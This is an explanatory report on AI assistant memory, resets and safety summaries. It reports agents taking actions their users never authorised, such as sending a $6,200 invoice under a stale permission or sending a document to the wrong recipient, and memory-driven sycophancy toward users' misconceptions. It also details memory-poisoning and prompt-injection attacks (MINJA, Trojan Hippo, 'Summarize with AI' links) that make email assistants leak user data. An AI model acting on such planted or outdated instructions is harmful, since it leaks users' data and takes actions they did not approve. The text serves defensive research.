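Finding such patterns requires keeping records, and many businesses don't want an AI company to keep theirs. Some have contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Companies including Microsoft restricted internal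 use of the models in response. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic reversed the policy less than three months after launching the models.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes another approach, which the company began testing with early customers in August. Its existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately. The new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity but can't read the text. A customer who wants to appeal can share the text.

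OpenAI planned to begin the wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September 2026. In its August description, it didn't explain how the system decides which interactions are related. This matters because an attacker can use several accounts, and if those accounts belong to different customers, each customer's records may contain only part of the attack. The system also doesn't cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

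### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described a narrower remedy for ChatGPT's consumer users. A person might reveal in one conversation that they intend to hurt someone, then ask a related but ordinary-looking question in the next. OpenAI developed *safety summaries* to connect the two. These are short factual notes, written by a model trained for safety reasoning, about earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. When a later conversation raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the notes to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or direct the person to help.

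OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and doesn't intend them as general memory or a way to personalize replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should take it into account.

Along with the summaries, OpenAI updated its policies and trained the model to recognize warning signs that build up over time. It then measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations, and reported these improvements:

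| Where the risk emerged | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The second row is the most relevant to resets. Within one conversation, the model may still have the earlier messages in its context, so the gains in the first row probably come more from the training than from the summaries. Even the second row may reflect both the training and the summaries, because OpenAI also trained the model to use the summaries carefully.

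OpenAI doesn't give the success rates behind these percentages. If they are relative gains, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of high-risk conversations without the intended response, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%.

OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention because an average of 4.34 could hide a few seriously wrong summaries. A summary that wrongly describes a novelist's research as a threat could make ChatGPT treat the writer as dangerous in an unrelated chat. In ordinary conversations, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. But it doesn't report a false alarm rate, which would be more informative because an average over everyday chats can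 easily hide a problem that affects few people.

OpenAI ran all these tests internally, using conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. The tests can't show how often the system misses real people in danger, or whether a safer reply changes what those people do. OpenAI also doesn't specify how long the "limited time" is, or whether users can see and correct summaries about themselves.

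The narrow scope protects privacy, but it seems to exclude a user in Brooks's position, with a growing delusion but no sign of suicidal or violent intent. It also seems to exclude someone who splits a cyberattack across several chats, although OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

### Resets that leave something behind

A user may want to undo only part of a session, for example when an agent has followed a bad idea for ten steps. Removing those steps from the context doesn't reverse what the agent did. Shah and Kathrotia explain that a complete rollback also has to restore the files, undo unfinished writes to persistent memory, and mark or delete the abandoned steps in the transcript so that they can't return. They cite work in which rewinding the chat alone failed, but saving a checkpoint of the system after each change to files or running programs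 allowed a proper restoration.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo outside actions, such as sending an email. Shah and Kathrotia point to a method that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding each outside action in a queue until the harness had checked it. An agent that restarts without a record of the messages and payments it has already sent may also send them twice.

The server's key-value cache can also preserve abandoned text. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that the preserved text changed 25 of 63 decisions. In the experiment, an agent had to deliver a sensitive document, and its instructions authorized only the finance desk to receive it. The agent then explored a branch in which a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message named a different recipient. The application rejected that branch, deleted it from the transcript and asked the agent to finish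 the task.

Zhang and Yang compared two versions of this last step. The server kept the cache from the rejected branch in one version and rebuilt it from the cleaned transcript in the other. Both versions sent the model the same new tokens, which never mentioned the wrong recipient. In each of the 25 decisions that changed, the agent with the old cache sent the document to the wrong recipient. In all 63 cases, that agent acted exactly as it would have with the rejected text still in the prompt.

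Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. The other three models never failed, although the old text was in their caches too. Text that merely stated a different recipient, without an explicit command, still caused 7 failures in 21 cases. When Zhang and Yang overwrote only the wrong recipient's name with the same number of neutral tokens, all 25 failures disappeared, so the extra length of the cache wasn't the cause.

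Two obvious safeguards didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and Yang told the model to distrust rejected content, failures fell from 25 to 14 out of 45 cases. Some remained because nothing in the cache marks the old text as rejected. They also tried "time travel", a feature of the popular agent framework LangGraph that returns an agent to an earlier saved state. It removed the branch from the transcript but not from the cache, and 25 of 45 cases still failed.

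The server can fix the fault by rebuilding the session's cache, cutting it back to its earlier length, or restoring a saved copy. Each method fixed the fault in every case where Zhang and Yang tested it. They estimate that on a server shared by 64 customers, repairing one session takes about a tenth of a second, while clearing and rebuilding everyone's cache takes 6.5 seconds.

Software such as vLLM, which reuses a cache only for matching text, avoids the fault. The experiment also used fairly small models, with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. A developer who uses one of those services can therefore confirm that the deleted text is gone from the transcript, but not that the model has stopped using it.

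## How persistent memory works and changes behavior

After a reset, anything the model should still know about a user has to come from persistent memory. In most products, this memory consists of short notes, in ordinary text, about the user and the work. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent with memory repeats less work, adjusts to a particular user or codebase, and can improve with experience without retraining.

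The notes are much shorter than the conversations they come from, so a model or a program has to choose what to keep. Like a compaction summary, the notes can leave out the limits on an instruction. A bad summary affects one session, but a bad memory entry can affect every later session that loads it.

### One permission in five steps

Suppose the owner of a small design firm uses an agent for billing and tells it, "While I'm away this week, send invoices under $500 without checking with me." The table shows what happens to that permission through the memory cycle.

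| Step | What happens | Resulting text or action |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A model extracts a note from the chat | "User allows invoices under $500 to go out unchecked while traveling" |
| Consolidation | A model merges the note with an older one about routine billing | "User wants invoices sent without checking" |
| Retrieval | A month later, the owner asks for help with a $6,200 invoice, and the harness searches memory for related notes | The merged note enters the context |
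| Use | The agent treats the note as current permission | The agent sends the invoice |
| Revision | The owner objects, and the harness saves a new note | "User wants to approve invoices," stored alongside the old note |

The first rewrite dropped the date, and the second dropped the trip and the amount. Nobody lied or attacked the system. The merged note is partly true, because the owner did once want invoices sent without checking, so it could easily pass a test of whether it matches something the user said.

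*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that serve several people. The system may save a temporary exception or a local convention from an interaction without the conditions that made it valid. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls such memory "silently authoritative" because the system later treats a passing remark as established knowledge.

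Ding and colleagues propose asking six things about any saved item: who authorized it, which users, tasks and times it covers, where it came from, whether it can change, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a command. A sentence can contain those answers, but nothing guarantees that they will survive the next rewrite. If the harness stored "expires Friday" and "maximum $500" in separate fields, ordinary code could check both before the agent sent anything.

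### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and OpenClaw

The three best-known chatbots all carry information between chats, but they differ in what they show the user. The descriptions here cover the features as launched up to the end of 2025, and menus and defaults may have changed since.

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. Saved memories are short entries, such as a food allergy, that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that it saves on its own. The user can read and delete them. The second kind, added in April 2025, draws on earlier chats without turning every detail into an entry, so the user can't check it line by line. Each kind has its own switch, and a temporary chat uses neither.

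Claude's memory is a summary that a model writes from past chats and updates regularly. Users can read it, edit it or turn memory off. Incognito chats don't add to memory. Each project has a separate summary, which helps keep one client's details out of another's work.

Gemini began using past chats automatically in August 2025, with the setting on by default. Users can turn it off or open a temporary chat that doesn't use past chats. They can also write a list of standing preferences.

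OpenClaw, the assistant Summer Yue used on her inbox, keeps its memory in text files. *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, a walkthrough of the program's code, explains that the agent writes to a general file called MEMORY.md or to a file named for the day, and that later sessions load these files automatically. A user can open them in any text editor and correct or delete a line.

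The agent decides what to save. Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw runs an extra turn, hidden from the user, in which the agent can write notes while the full history is still available. These notes could preserve a standing instruction that the summary would drop, but only if the agent thinks the instruction is worth saving. They could also make permanent an instruction that was meant for one afternoon.

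Saved text can still fail to reach the model. OpenClaw loads files describing the agent's personality and the user's preferences at the start of each session. If a file is too long, the harness cuts the middle, using about 70% of the allowed space for the beginning and 20% for the end. A rule in the part that was cut is missing from the context, though the user can still see it in the file on disk.

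### What memory improves

Memory helps most obviously when a task depends on information found only in an earlier session. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) tested seven models on requests that left out a necessary detail. The models completed none of the requests without memory, and 53.9% when they received a note with the detail and a label showing that the user had authorized its use.

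The benefit for personal advice is less consistent. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) compared seven memory systems with giving the model the full earlier conversation. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, one system called A-Mem raised accuracy on personalized requests from 45.7% to 55.3%. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy was 60.3% with the full conversation and between 35.0% and 58.3% with the memory systems. A memory system may help a weak model by picking out the relevant details, while a stronger model can find them itself and loses whatever the system leaves out. Once months of chats no longer fit in the context window, however, the model can't be given the full conversation.

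Retrieving the right note doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the harness retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely changed this. Even when agents had a full transcript instead of retrieved notes, they failed to use up to half of the facts they had in some tasks. A memory product's score for recalling facts can therefore overstate how much it helps people finish their work.

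### Claims that lose their limits

Most of Zhan and colleagues' study concerns a failure they call *authority collapse*, in which consolidation keeps a claim but drops the limits on what an agent may do with it. Whether a user says they live in Seattle or a third party reports it, the stored note can become "The user lives in Seattle," but only the user's own statement would justify changing the address in their profile. This can happen even when the claim is true. A calendar tool may correctly show that an hour is free, but that doesn't mean the user has decided to book it.

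The experiment used 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task, but the claim came from the user in one and from a source that couldn't authorize the task in the other. Zhan and colleagues combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. They adapted five of the sets from widely used memory systems, so the results apply to those instructions in a common test setup rather than to the finished products.

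In 48 of the 49 combinations, authority collapse occurred at least once in 350 tries. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims ended up in memory without their limits. The systems dropped 74.0% of the claims altogether and kept only 8.2% with the limits intact, so about two-thirds of the claims that survived had lost their limits. The 17.8% rate would have been higher if the systems had remembered more. The one combination with no collapse, GPT-5.5 with an older set of instructions from Mem0, saved none of the claims.

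Another test, with minimal instructions, supports the same conclusion. Telling the models to keep the marked claim raised the share they kept from 25.3% to 83.5%, but the share that lost its limits also rose, from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement by the user reduced the second share to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims. A developer who improves recall without such an instruction could cause more claims to lose their limits.

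Zhan and colleagues then gave agents the notes directly and counted how often an agent took an action that the original source didn't permit, and how often it completed the same action when the user had permitted it.

| What the agent received | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
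| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source, and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the note contained only the claim, agents acted equally often with and without permission, as expected, because the note was the same in both cases. The general warning made them more hesitant either way. Only the label let them tell whether they had permission, and even under the best condition GPT-5.4 mini took 13.4% of the forbidden actions.

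In a real system, software has to assign the labels. When a model assigned them in a full run from conversation to action, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and completed permitted actions rose from 139 to 140. These are very good results for a simple addition, but they come from one pairing of models chosen because it did well on earlier tests.

The labels wouldn't have stopped the $6,200 invoice, because this benchmark counts anything the user states directly as authorized, and the owner did state the permission. Zhan and colleagues tested limits based on who made a claim, but the owner's limits concerned time and amount, which need their own fields.

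### Outdated entries

A note can also become wrong when the world changes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated an agent that remembered which way of using its tools had worked for each kind of task, then reversed which ways worked. After the full reversal, the agent succeeded 30.9% of the time with no memory and 21.0% with a memory that kept every entry active. It succeeded 95.0% of the time when the harness withdrew entries that new evidence contradicted. A version that ran on real files gave almost the same results.

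Fixed programs made the agent's choices in these simulations, so the percentages aren't estimates for a language model. They do show how memory can be worse than none, and Zhou and colleagues give a condition for it:

r × f > b

Here r is the chance that the harness retrieves an outdated entry, f is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the gain in success from entries that are still correct. If the harness retrieves an outdated entry 60% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, outdated entries lower the success rate by 30 percentage points. Memory is worthwhile only if the correct entries raise it by more than that.

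Withdrawing an entry takes it out of normal retrieval but keeps a copy in an archive, so that someone can later see what the agent believed. Zhou and colleagues' default settings require at least three outcomes before an entry is withdrawn. That makes sense for a tool that sometimes fails by chance, but it is too slow for a permission such as the invoice note, which the owner's first objection should cancel immediately.

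The method also depends on recognizing that two entries are about the same thing. Zhou and colleagues used fixed categories for this, which everyday conversation doesn't supply. If someone mentions a new job in another city, that doesn't explicitly contradict a saved note about their usual train, but the note is probably out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 conflicts between old and new information across more than 100 everyday topics. The models struggled to recognize when one change should invalidate related memories. They also often accepted an outdated assumption if the user's question contained it.

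Keeping an old note alongside its update and relying on the model to choose between them works poorly, at least with small models. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when the memory service Mem0 retrieved only the updated preference, and 26% of the time when it retrieved both versions. With A-Mem, which retrieved both almost every time, the model scored 24%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used an outdated preference in 16% of cases when it had the full conversation, 41% with Mem0 and 49% with a system called LightMem. Other systems raised the rate by less, to between 22% and 25%. Extracted notes may not show which statement came later, as a full conversation does.

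How a system extracts notes may also matter. *When Does Memory Help?* reports that in one set of tasks, outdated records did more harm when a language model wrote the notes than when fixed text patterns did, because the model accepted bad records that the patterns rejected. The effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so this evidence is tentative. Harm from outdated records was statistically significant for only one of the systems tested, a hybrid design.

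### Memory shared between users

Companies may want one agent to serve a whole team and learn from everyone. Yang and colleagues studied what happens when one person's reasonable choice carries over to someone else. In one case, a user asked an agent to post meeting notes in a workspace's #general channel. The agent said the channel was for official announcements and suggested #random, and the user agreed. Later, another user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general. The agent posted it in #random instead and reached half as many people.

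Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions to cause trouble and paired them with related tasks that the agent could otherwise do correctly. They tested them on two GPT-4o agents, a workspace agent that kept everyone's messages in its context and one that answered questions about hospital databases from a shared memory of past solutions. The later user's results got worse in 57% of runs in the workspace and in 60% and 71% on the two hospital databases. These figures show how easily a misleading convention spreads once it is in shared memory, but not how often an ordinary office would have the problem. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

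Many of these errors were hard to notice. On one hospital database, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, and on the other, 59% were. In the remaining failures, the agent gave no answer, which a user would notice.

To reduce this contamination, a model rewrote each interaction to remove personal preferences and local conventions before the harness saved it. Contamination in the workspace fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the saved solutions included program code. For example, the rewrite deleted a request to round costs, but the saved code still rounded them, and the agent reused that code.

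Shared memory can also disclose private information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which a single search covered everyone's entries and returned the wrong person's. Any one of three measures blocked this: giving each user a separate store, filtering the search by owner, or checking each result's owner before the model saw it. These checks are ordinary code, so developers have little excuse for leaving them out. They don't prevent the survey from going to the wrong channel, because everyone on that team was supposed to have access to the memory.

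### Memory and agreement with the user

Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Memory could make this worse, because the user's opinions are in the context even when the current question doesn't mention them. *PersistBench* (2026) treats a response shaped by memory as sycophantic only when the question calls for a neutral, factual answer that shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs, so recommending vegetarian food to a vegetarian doesn't count.

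Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. Models generally became more likely to give overly affirmative replies when they had context about the user, and memory profiles were associated with the largest increases. Models also became more likely to reflect a user's viewpoint, but only when they could infer it accurately from the context. The use of real interactions is a strength of the study, but 38 people is a small sample, and the size of the effect varied with the model and the type of context.

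Studies from 2026 control the saved information more tightly. Xiang and colleagues preceded factual questions with memories that contained a common false belief, such as the user having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of answers that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, separated the effect of memory software from that of the conversation. They generated chats in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked the model a related question, giving it either the full chat or the notes that a commercial memory service had made from it. They counted how often a model that answered correctly with no history switched to the wrong answer the user had favored. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.2.

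| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0. The closed models did better overall than the open-weight ones.

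The effect on science and medicine was small, and the moral results are harder to interpret. Most people agree on the answers to the moral questions, but a note about a user's moral beliefs can look like a preference the model should respect. Some of the changed answers may be misplaced personalization rather than the model abandoning its knowledge. They still count as wrong on the benchmark, and a user who wants an independent opinion wouldn't get one.

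Bensal and colleagues trace much of the increase to how memory services extract notes from chats. A service may save what the user believed and leave out the assistant's correction. When the assistant in the original chat criticized the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. Mem0's notes for these chats averaged 47 tokens, which leaves little room to record both sides of a disagreement.

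Xiang and colleagues' results don't entirely fit this explanation. In their factual test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user's belief in 18.7% of answers with no memory, 32.7% with the full conversation and 32% to 43% with memory systems, so the full conversation alone was enough to produce most of the increase. One possible reason is that the assistant in Bensal and colleagues' chats often corrected the user, and the notes lost those corrections. If nobody challenged the belief, the full conversation contains no correction either. The models also differed, and GPT-5.2 is probably better at resisting a mistaken user than DeepSeek's smaller model.

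A user's earlier beliefs can also correct the model. When the user in the earlier chat was right and the model would have been wrong, the history or the notes led the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral questions and 38% to 43% of science questions. On science, the memory services did about as well as the full chat. A memory system that made models ignore users' beliefs would lose this benefit.

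Profiles may also reinforce themselves. The survey of memory security cites a study in which agents repeated or took for granted personal attributes from a user's profile. The user's replies then went back into memory and strengthened the profile. In this way, a guess about someone's politics or health could come to look well supported even though the person never volunteered that information.

Simple instructions are a weak remedy. When Xiang and colleagues told models to use memory only when appropriate, accuracy rose by about 32 percentage points in cases where the full conversation contained evidence against the user's view, but fell by 13 to 21 points on personalized requests. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average in every setup they tested, so it isn't a reliable way to expose an answer that memory has distorted.

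Changing what the system saves worked better. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 with GPT-5.2 and also checked whether the system could still recall facts from long conversations:

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also cover the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
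| Summaries in place of extracted notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as the notes, so the improvement didn't come from saving more text. But neither of the two best versions is ready for a product. Bensal and colleagues included the assistant's replies by labeling them as the user's messages, and Mem0 often recorded the misconception and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user. New summaries couldn't update earlier ones, so they would eventually contradict each other and again leave the system with outdated entries.

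Users can reduce this sycophancy by telling the chatbot explicitly when they have changed their mind. In chats where the user accepted the assistant's correction and said so, sycophancy on moral questions dropped from 42.1% to 6.9% with Mem0 and from 31.0% to 5.8% with MemOS. These services evidently give much more weight to what the user says than to what the assistant says.

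## How planted memories outlast the session

The memory errors described so far can happen without an attacker. In *memory poisoning*, an attacker plants false or hostile content in an agent's persistent memory to affect later sessions. This often begins with *prompt injection*, in which a model reads an email, web page or file and follows instructions hidden there as though its user had written them. A session reset clears the source from the context, but any note the agent saved from it stays in memory.

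### One email, two sessions

An attack on an email assistant has four stages:

1. Entry: the user asks the assistant to read new mail, and one message contains hidden instructions.
2. Storage: the harness saves a note that includes them. Nothing unusual appears on the user's screen.
3. Recall: weeks later, the user asks a tax question and mentions an income. The harness finds the note and adds it to the context.
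4. Effect: the assistant follows the note and emails the user's message to the attacker.

A defense that checks one turn at a time can miss this because no single turn contains the whole attack. The first session ends with a saved note and no harmful action. By the second, the email is gone and the user's question is genuine. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* points out that the poisoning is over before the harmful action begins.

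Models also trust planted instructions more once they are saved to memory. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that the harness loads saved memories into the system prompt, which models trust more than the contents of an email. Defenses that check tool results for instructions no longer apply to the planted instructions at that point.

### Three ways into memory

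The main ways to plant a memory differ in how much access the attacker needs. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker writes directly to the memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, which uses only ordinary queries. Das and colleagues' Trojan Hippo enters through content the agent reads.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Agents tested | Success rate |
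|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Permission to write to the store | Driving, question answering, medical records | At least 80%, with under 0.1% of entries poisoned |
| MINJA | An ordinary account, on an agent whose users share one memory | Shopping, question answering, medical records | 98.2% at planting entries, 76.8% at changing later answers |
| Trojan Hippo | The ability to email the user, and knowledge of the agent's design | An email assistant with four types of memory | Up to 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini |

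These rates measure different things, so they can't be compared to find the most dangerous attack. Some published rates count only cases in which the harness retrieved the planted entry. For another attack, InjecMEM, the survey gives a rate of 76.6% for those cases and 35.6% overall.

AgentPoison makes the strongest assumption about what an attacker can do. The attacker writes entries into the agent's memory, and these take effect when a later query contains a particular trigger. Dong and colleagues object that attackers often can't write to an agent's memory or control other people's queries. The attack is most relevant when the attacker is an insider or when many people can edit the knowledge base.

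In MINJA's medical test, the attacker led the agent to save a note that one patient's data was now filed under another patient's ID. When someone later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved that note as an example and looked up the wrong person. The attack's success rate ranged from 57% for swapped patients to 99% for swapped products in a shopping agent.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that MINJA is much less effective when the memory already holds correct records on the same subject. With GPT-4o-mini, its success rate fell from 62% with an empty memory to about 7% with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. The test used only one pair of patients, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, raising the number of other users' queries from 25 to 100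 lowered the success rate from 69% to 31% when the attack swapped patients, but the rate stayed above 80% when it swapped medications or products. Those queries didn't concern the target, which may explain why they offered less protection.

Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account, but it doesn't stop Trojan Hippo, which enters through the victim's own assistant. Das and colleagues planted one email, ran 100 harmless sessions, and then had the user mention something sensitive. They counted an attack as successful only if all the personal information in that message reached the attacker.

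| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of notes the agent keeps | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent conversations kept in context | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The attack did not steadily weaken over the 100 sessions. An automated search tuned the emails for the first two models. GPT-5 received the emails tuned for GPT-5-mini, so its rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

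Results for other models vary widely. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark without defenses. No attacks succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, but 80% succeeded on Kimi K2.5 with two of the four memory types. Each setup had 20 cases, so where no attacks succeeded, the true rate could still be up to about 14%.

Attackers can also plant memories through web pages. The survey describes an attack called eTAMP, in which an agent takes in hostile content from a page during normal browsing, without the attacker ever contacting the agent.

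### Attempts in real products

Security researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning in deployed products. Das and colleagues cite work by Johann Rehberger on ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025 and on Gemini in 2025, and by the security company Radware on ChatGPT in 2026. They describe most such demonstrations as proofs of concept that surfaced briefly before companies patched the flaws. These cases show that the products were vulnerable, but not that criminals used the same methods to steal data.

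Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence assistants' memories for marketing. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in fields including health and finance. Free tools for adding such buttons are available online.

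Microsoft observed attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anyone received worse advice. In a demonstration with a fictional website, it showed an assistant listing the site as trusted after a click. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported in its Copilot. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business that fails after taking biased investment advice, are hypothetical.

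These buttons are hard to defend against because the assistant receives the request as if the user had typed it. A harness would have to treat text from a link as untrusted until the user confirms it.

### Screening and expiry

The most obvious defense is to check content before saving it. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious queries. A prompt written for the medical attack caught 261 of 270 malicious medical queries but none of the malicious shopping or general ones. A broader prompt caught 53 of 135 malicious shopping queries and 29 of 90 general ones, but on one medical dataset it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. Sunil and colleagues tried giving each entry a trust score, but depending on the threshold, their filter could block every entry or miss subtle attacks.

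Other defenses check memories when the harness retrieves them. A-MemGuard has the model reason separately from several related memories and treats disagreement between the results as a warning sign. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that this doesn't suit memories made up of plain facts, which contain no reasoning to compare. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with searchable conversations, A-MemGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on Kimi K2.5 only from 80% to 70%. Having a model inspect each retrieved entry reduced it to zero.

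Even a good check of individual memory entries can miss an attack spread across several of them. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, an attack in which every stored experience is harmless when judged individually but the combination causes harm. Fu and colleagues' scattered fragments worked similarly within one prompt.

Expiry limits how long a planted entry can last, but an attacker using MINJA can plant one just before the victim uses the agent. The survey also cites research in which later memory updates renewed a planted instruction. A system that keeps its most-used entries can also retain a planted one if it is retrieved often. Expiry may help an attacker if it removes the genuine records that protected the agent in Sunil and colleagues' test.

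### Separating trusted and untrusted content

Screening depends on recognizing hostile text. The harness can avoid this by using the content's source to decide what to save or what the agent may do. Das and colleagues tested three source-based defenses and a simple length limit. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable past conversations.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Average success on ordinary tasks | What suffered |
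|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | – |
| Save only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own suggestions |
| Save nothing after the agent reads email | 5% | 71% | Remembering sessions that involved email |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Details in longer entries |
| Label sources and restrict sending | 0% | 71% | Sending email after reading it |

The length limit was the weakest defense because attackers can write shorter instructions. When the memory was a list of notes instead of searchable conversations, the limit didn't reduce Gemini's 85% rate.

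Source labels gave the strongest protection. The harness marks a session as untrusted once the agent reads an email or loads an untrusted memory. The mark lasts until the session ends, and the harness copies it to everything saved in that session. Code blocks all sending tools in any marked session. A planted note keeps its mark, so loading it in a later session also blocks the email that would leak the user's data. Das and colleagues proved that this attack can't succeed if the harness applies the rules correctly. But the assistant also can't reply to an email it has just read, so it is of little use unless the user sends each reply. The rules also don't stop a planted note from biasing an answer.

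A defense with correct rules can still fail if the code that applies them has a mistake. When Jiang and colleagues ran this defense with GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded with each of two memory types. They found that the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that controlled sending.

Labels on untrusted content also have to carry over to any rewritten version of it. According to the survey, untrusted content can look authoritative when a summary includes it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several invented sources agree on it. If a harness labels an email but not the summary made from it, the label offers no protection when the model reads the summary.

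### How PerMIT works

PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues at Stony Brook University and Amazon described in October 2026, requests approval for individual pieces of untrusted content instead of blocking whole sessions. A protected model plans the work and calls tools, but it can't read untrusted memories. A second model can search those memories but has no tools. When the second model finds something, the protected model receives only a *handle*, a reference that reveals nothing about the content.

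Suppose a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to a relative, and the number is in a saved web page. The second model finds the number, and the protected model puts its handle in the email. Before the email is sent, the harness shows a person or another model the exact text behind the handle, its source and the tool that will use it. If the text is a planted instruction, the reviewer can reject it, which stops the email.

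Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design. *Action integrity* means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, in that exact form, for that tool. *Reasoning integrity* compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same starting state, typed input and random choices but different untrusted memories:

D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

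D is the complete record of what the harness displayed and what the reviewer decided, and B is the protected model's behavior. If D is the same in two cases, B is the same too, so hidden content can influence the model only through what the harness showed the reviewer.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified both properties for the core single-user design. It did not check that a working product follows the design or that reviewers make good decisions. Some extensions, including memory shared between users, have only proofs on paper.

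In tests with four models, no attacks succeeded when a language model reviewer decided which requests to accept. Even when the harness accepted every request, only between 0% and 10% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from keeping untrusted text away from the protected model. Jiang and colleagues didn't test attacks tuned to deceive the reviewer.

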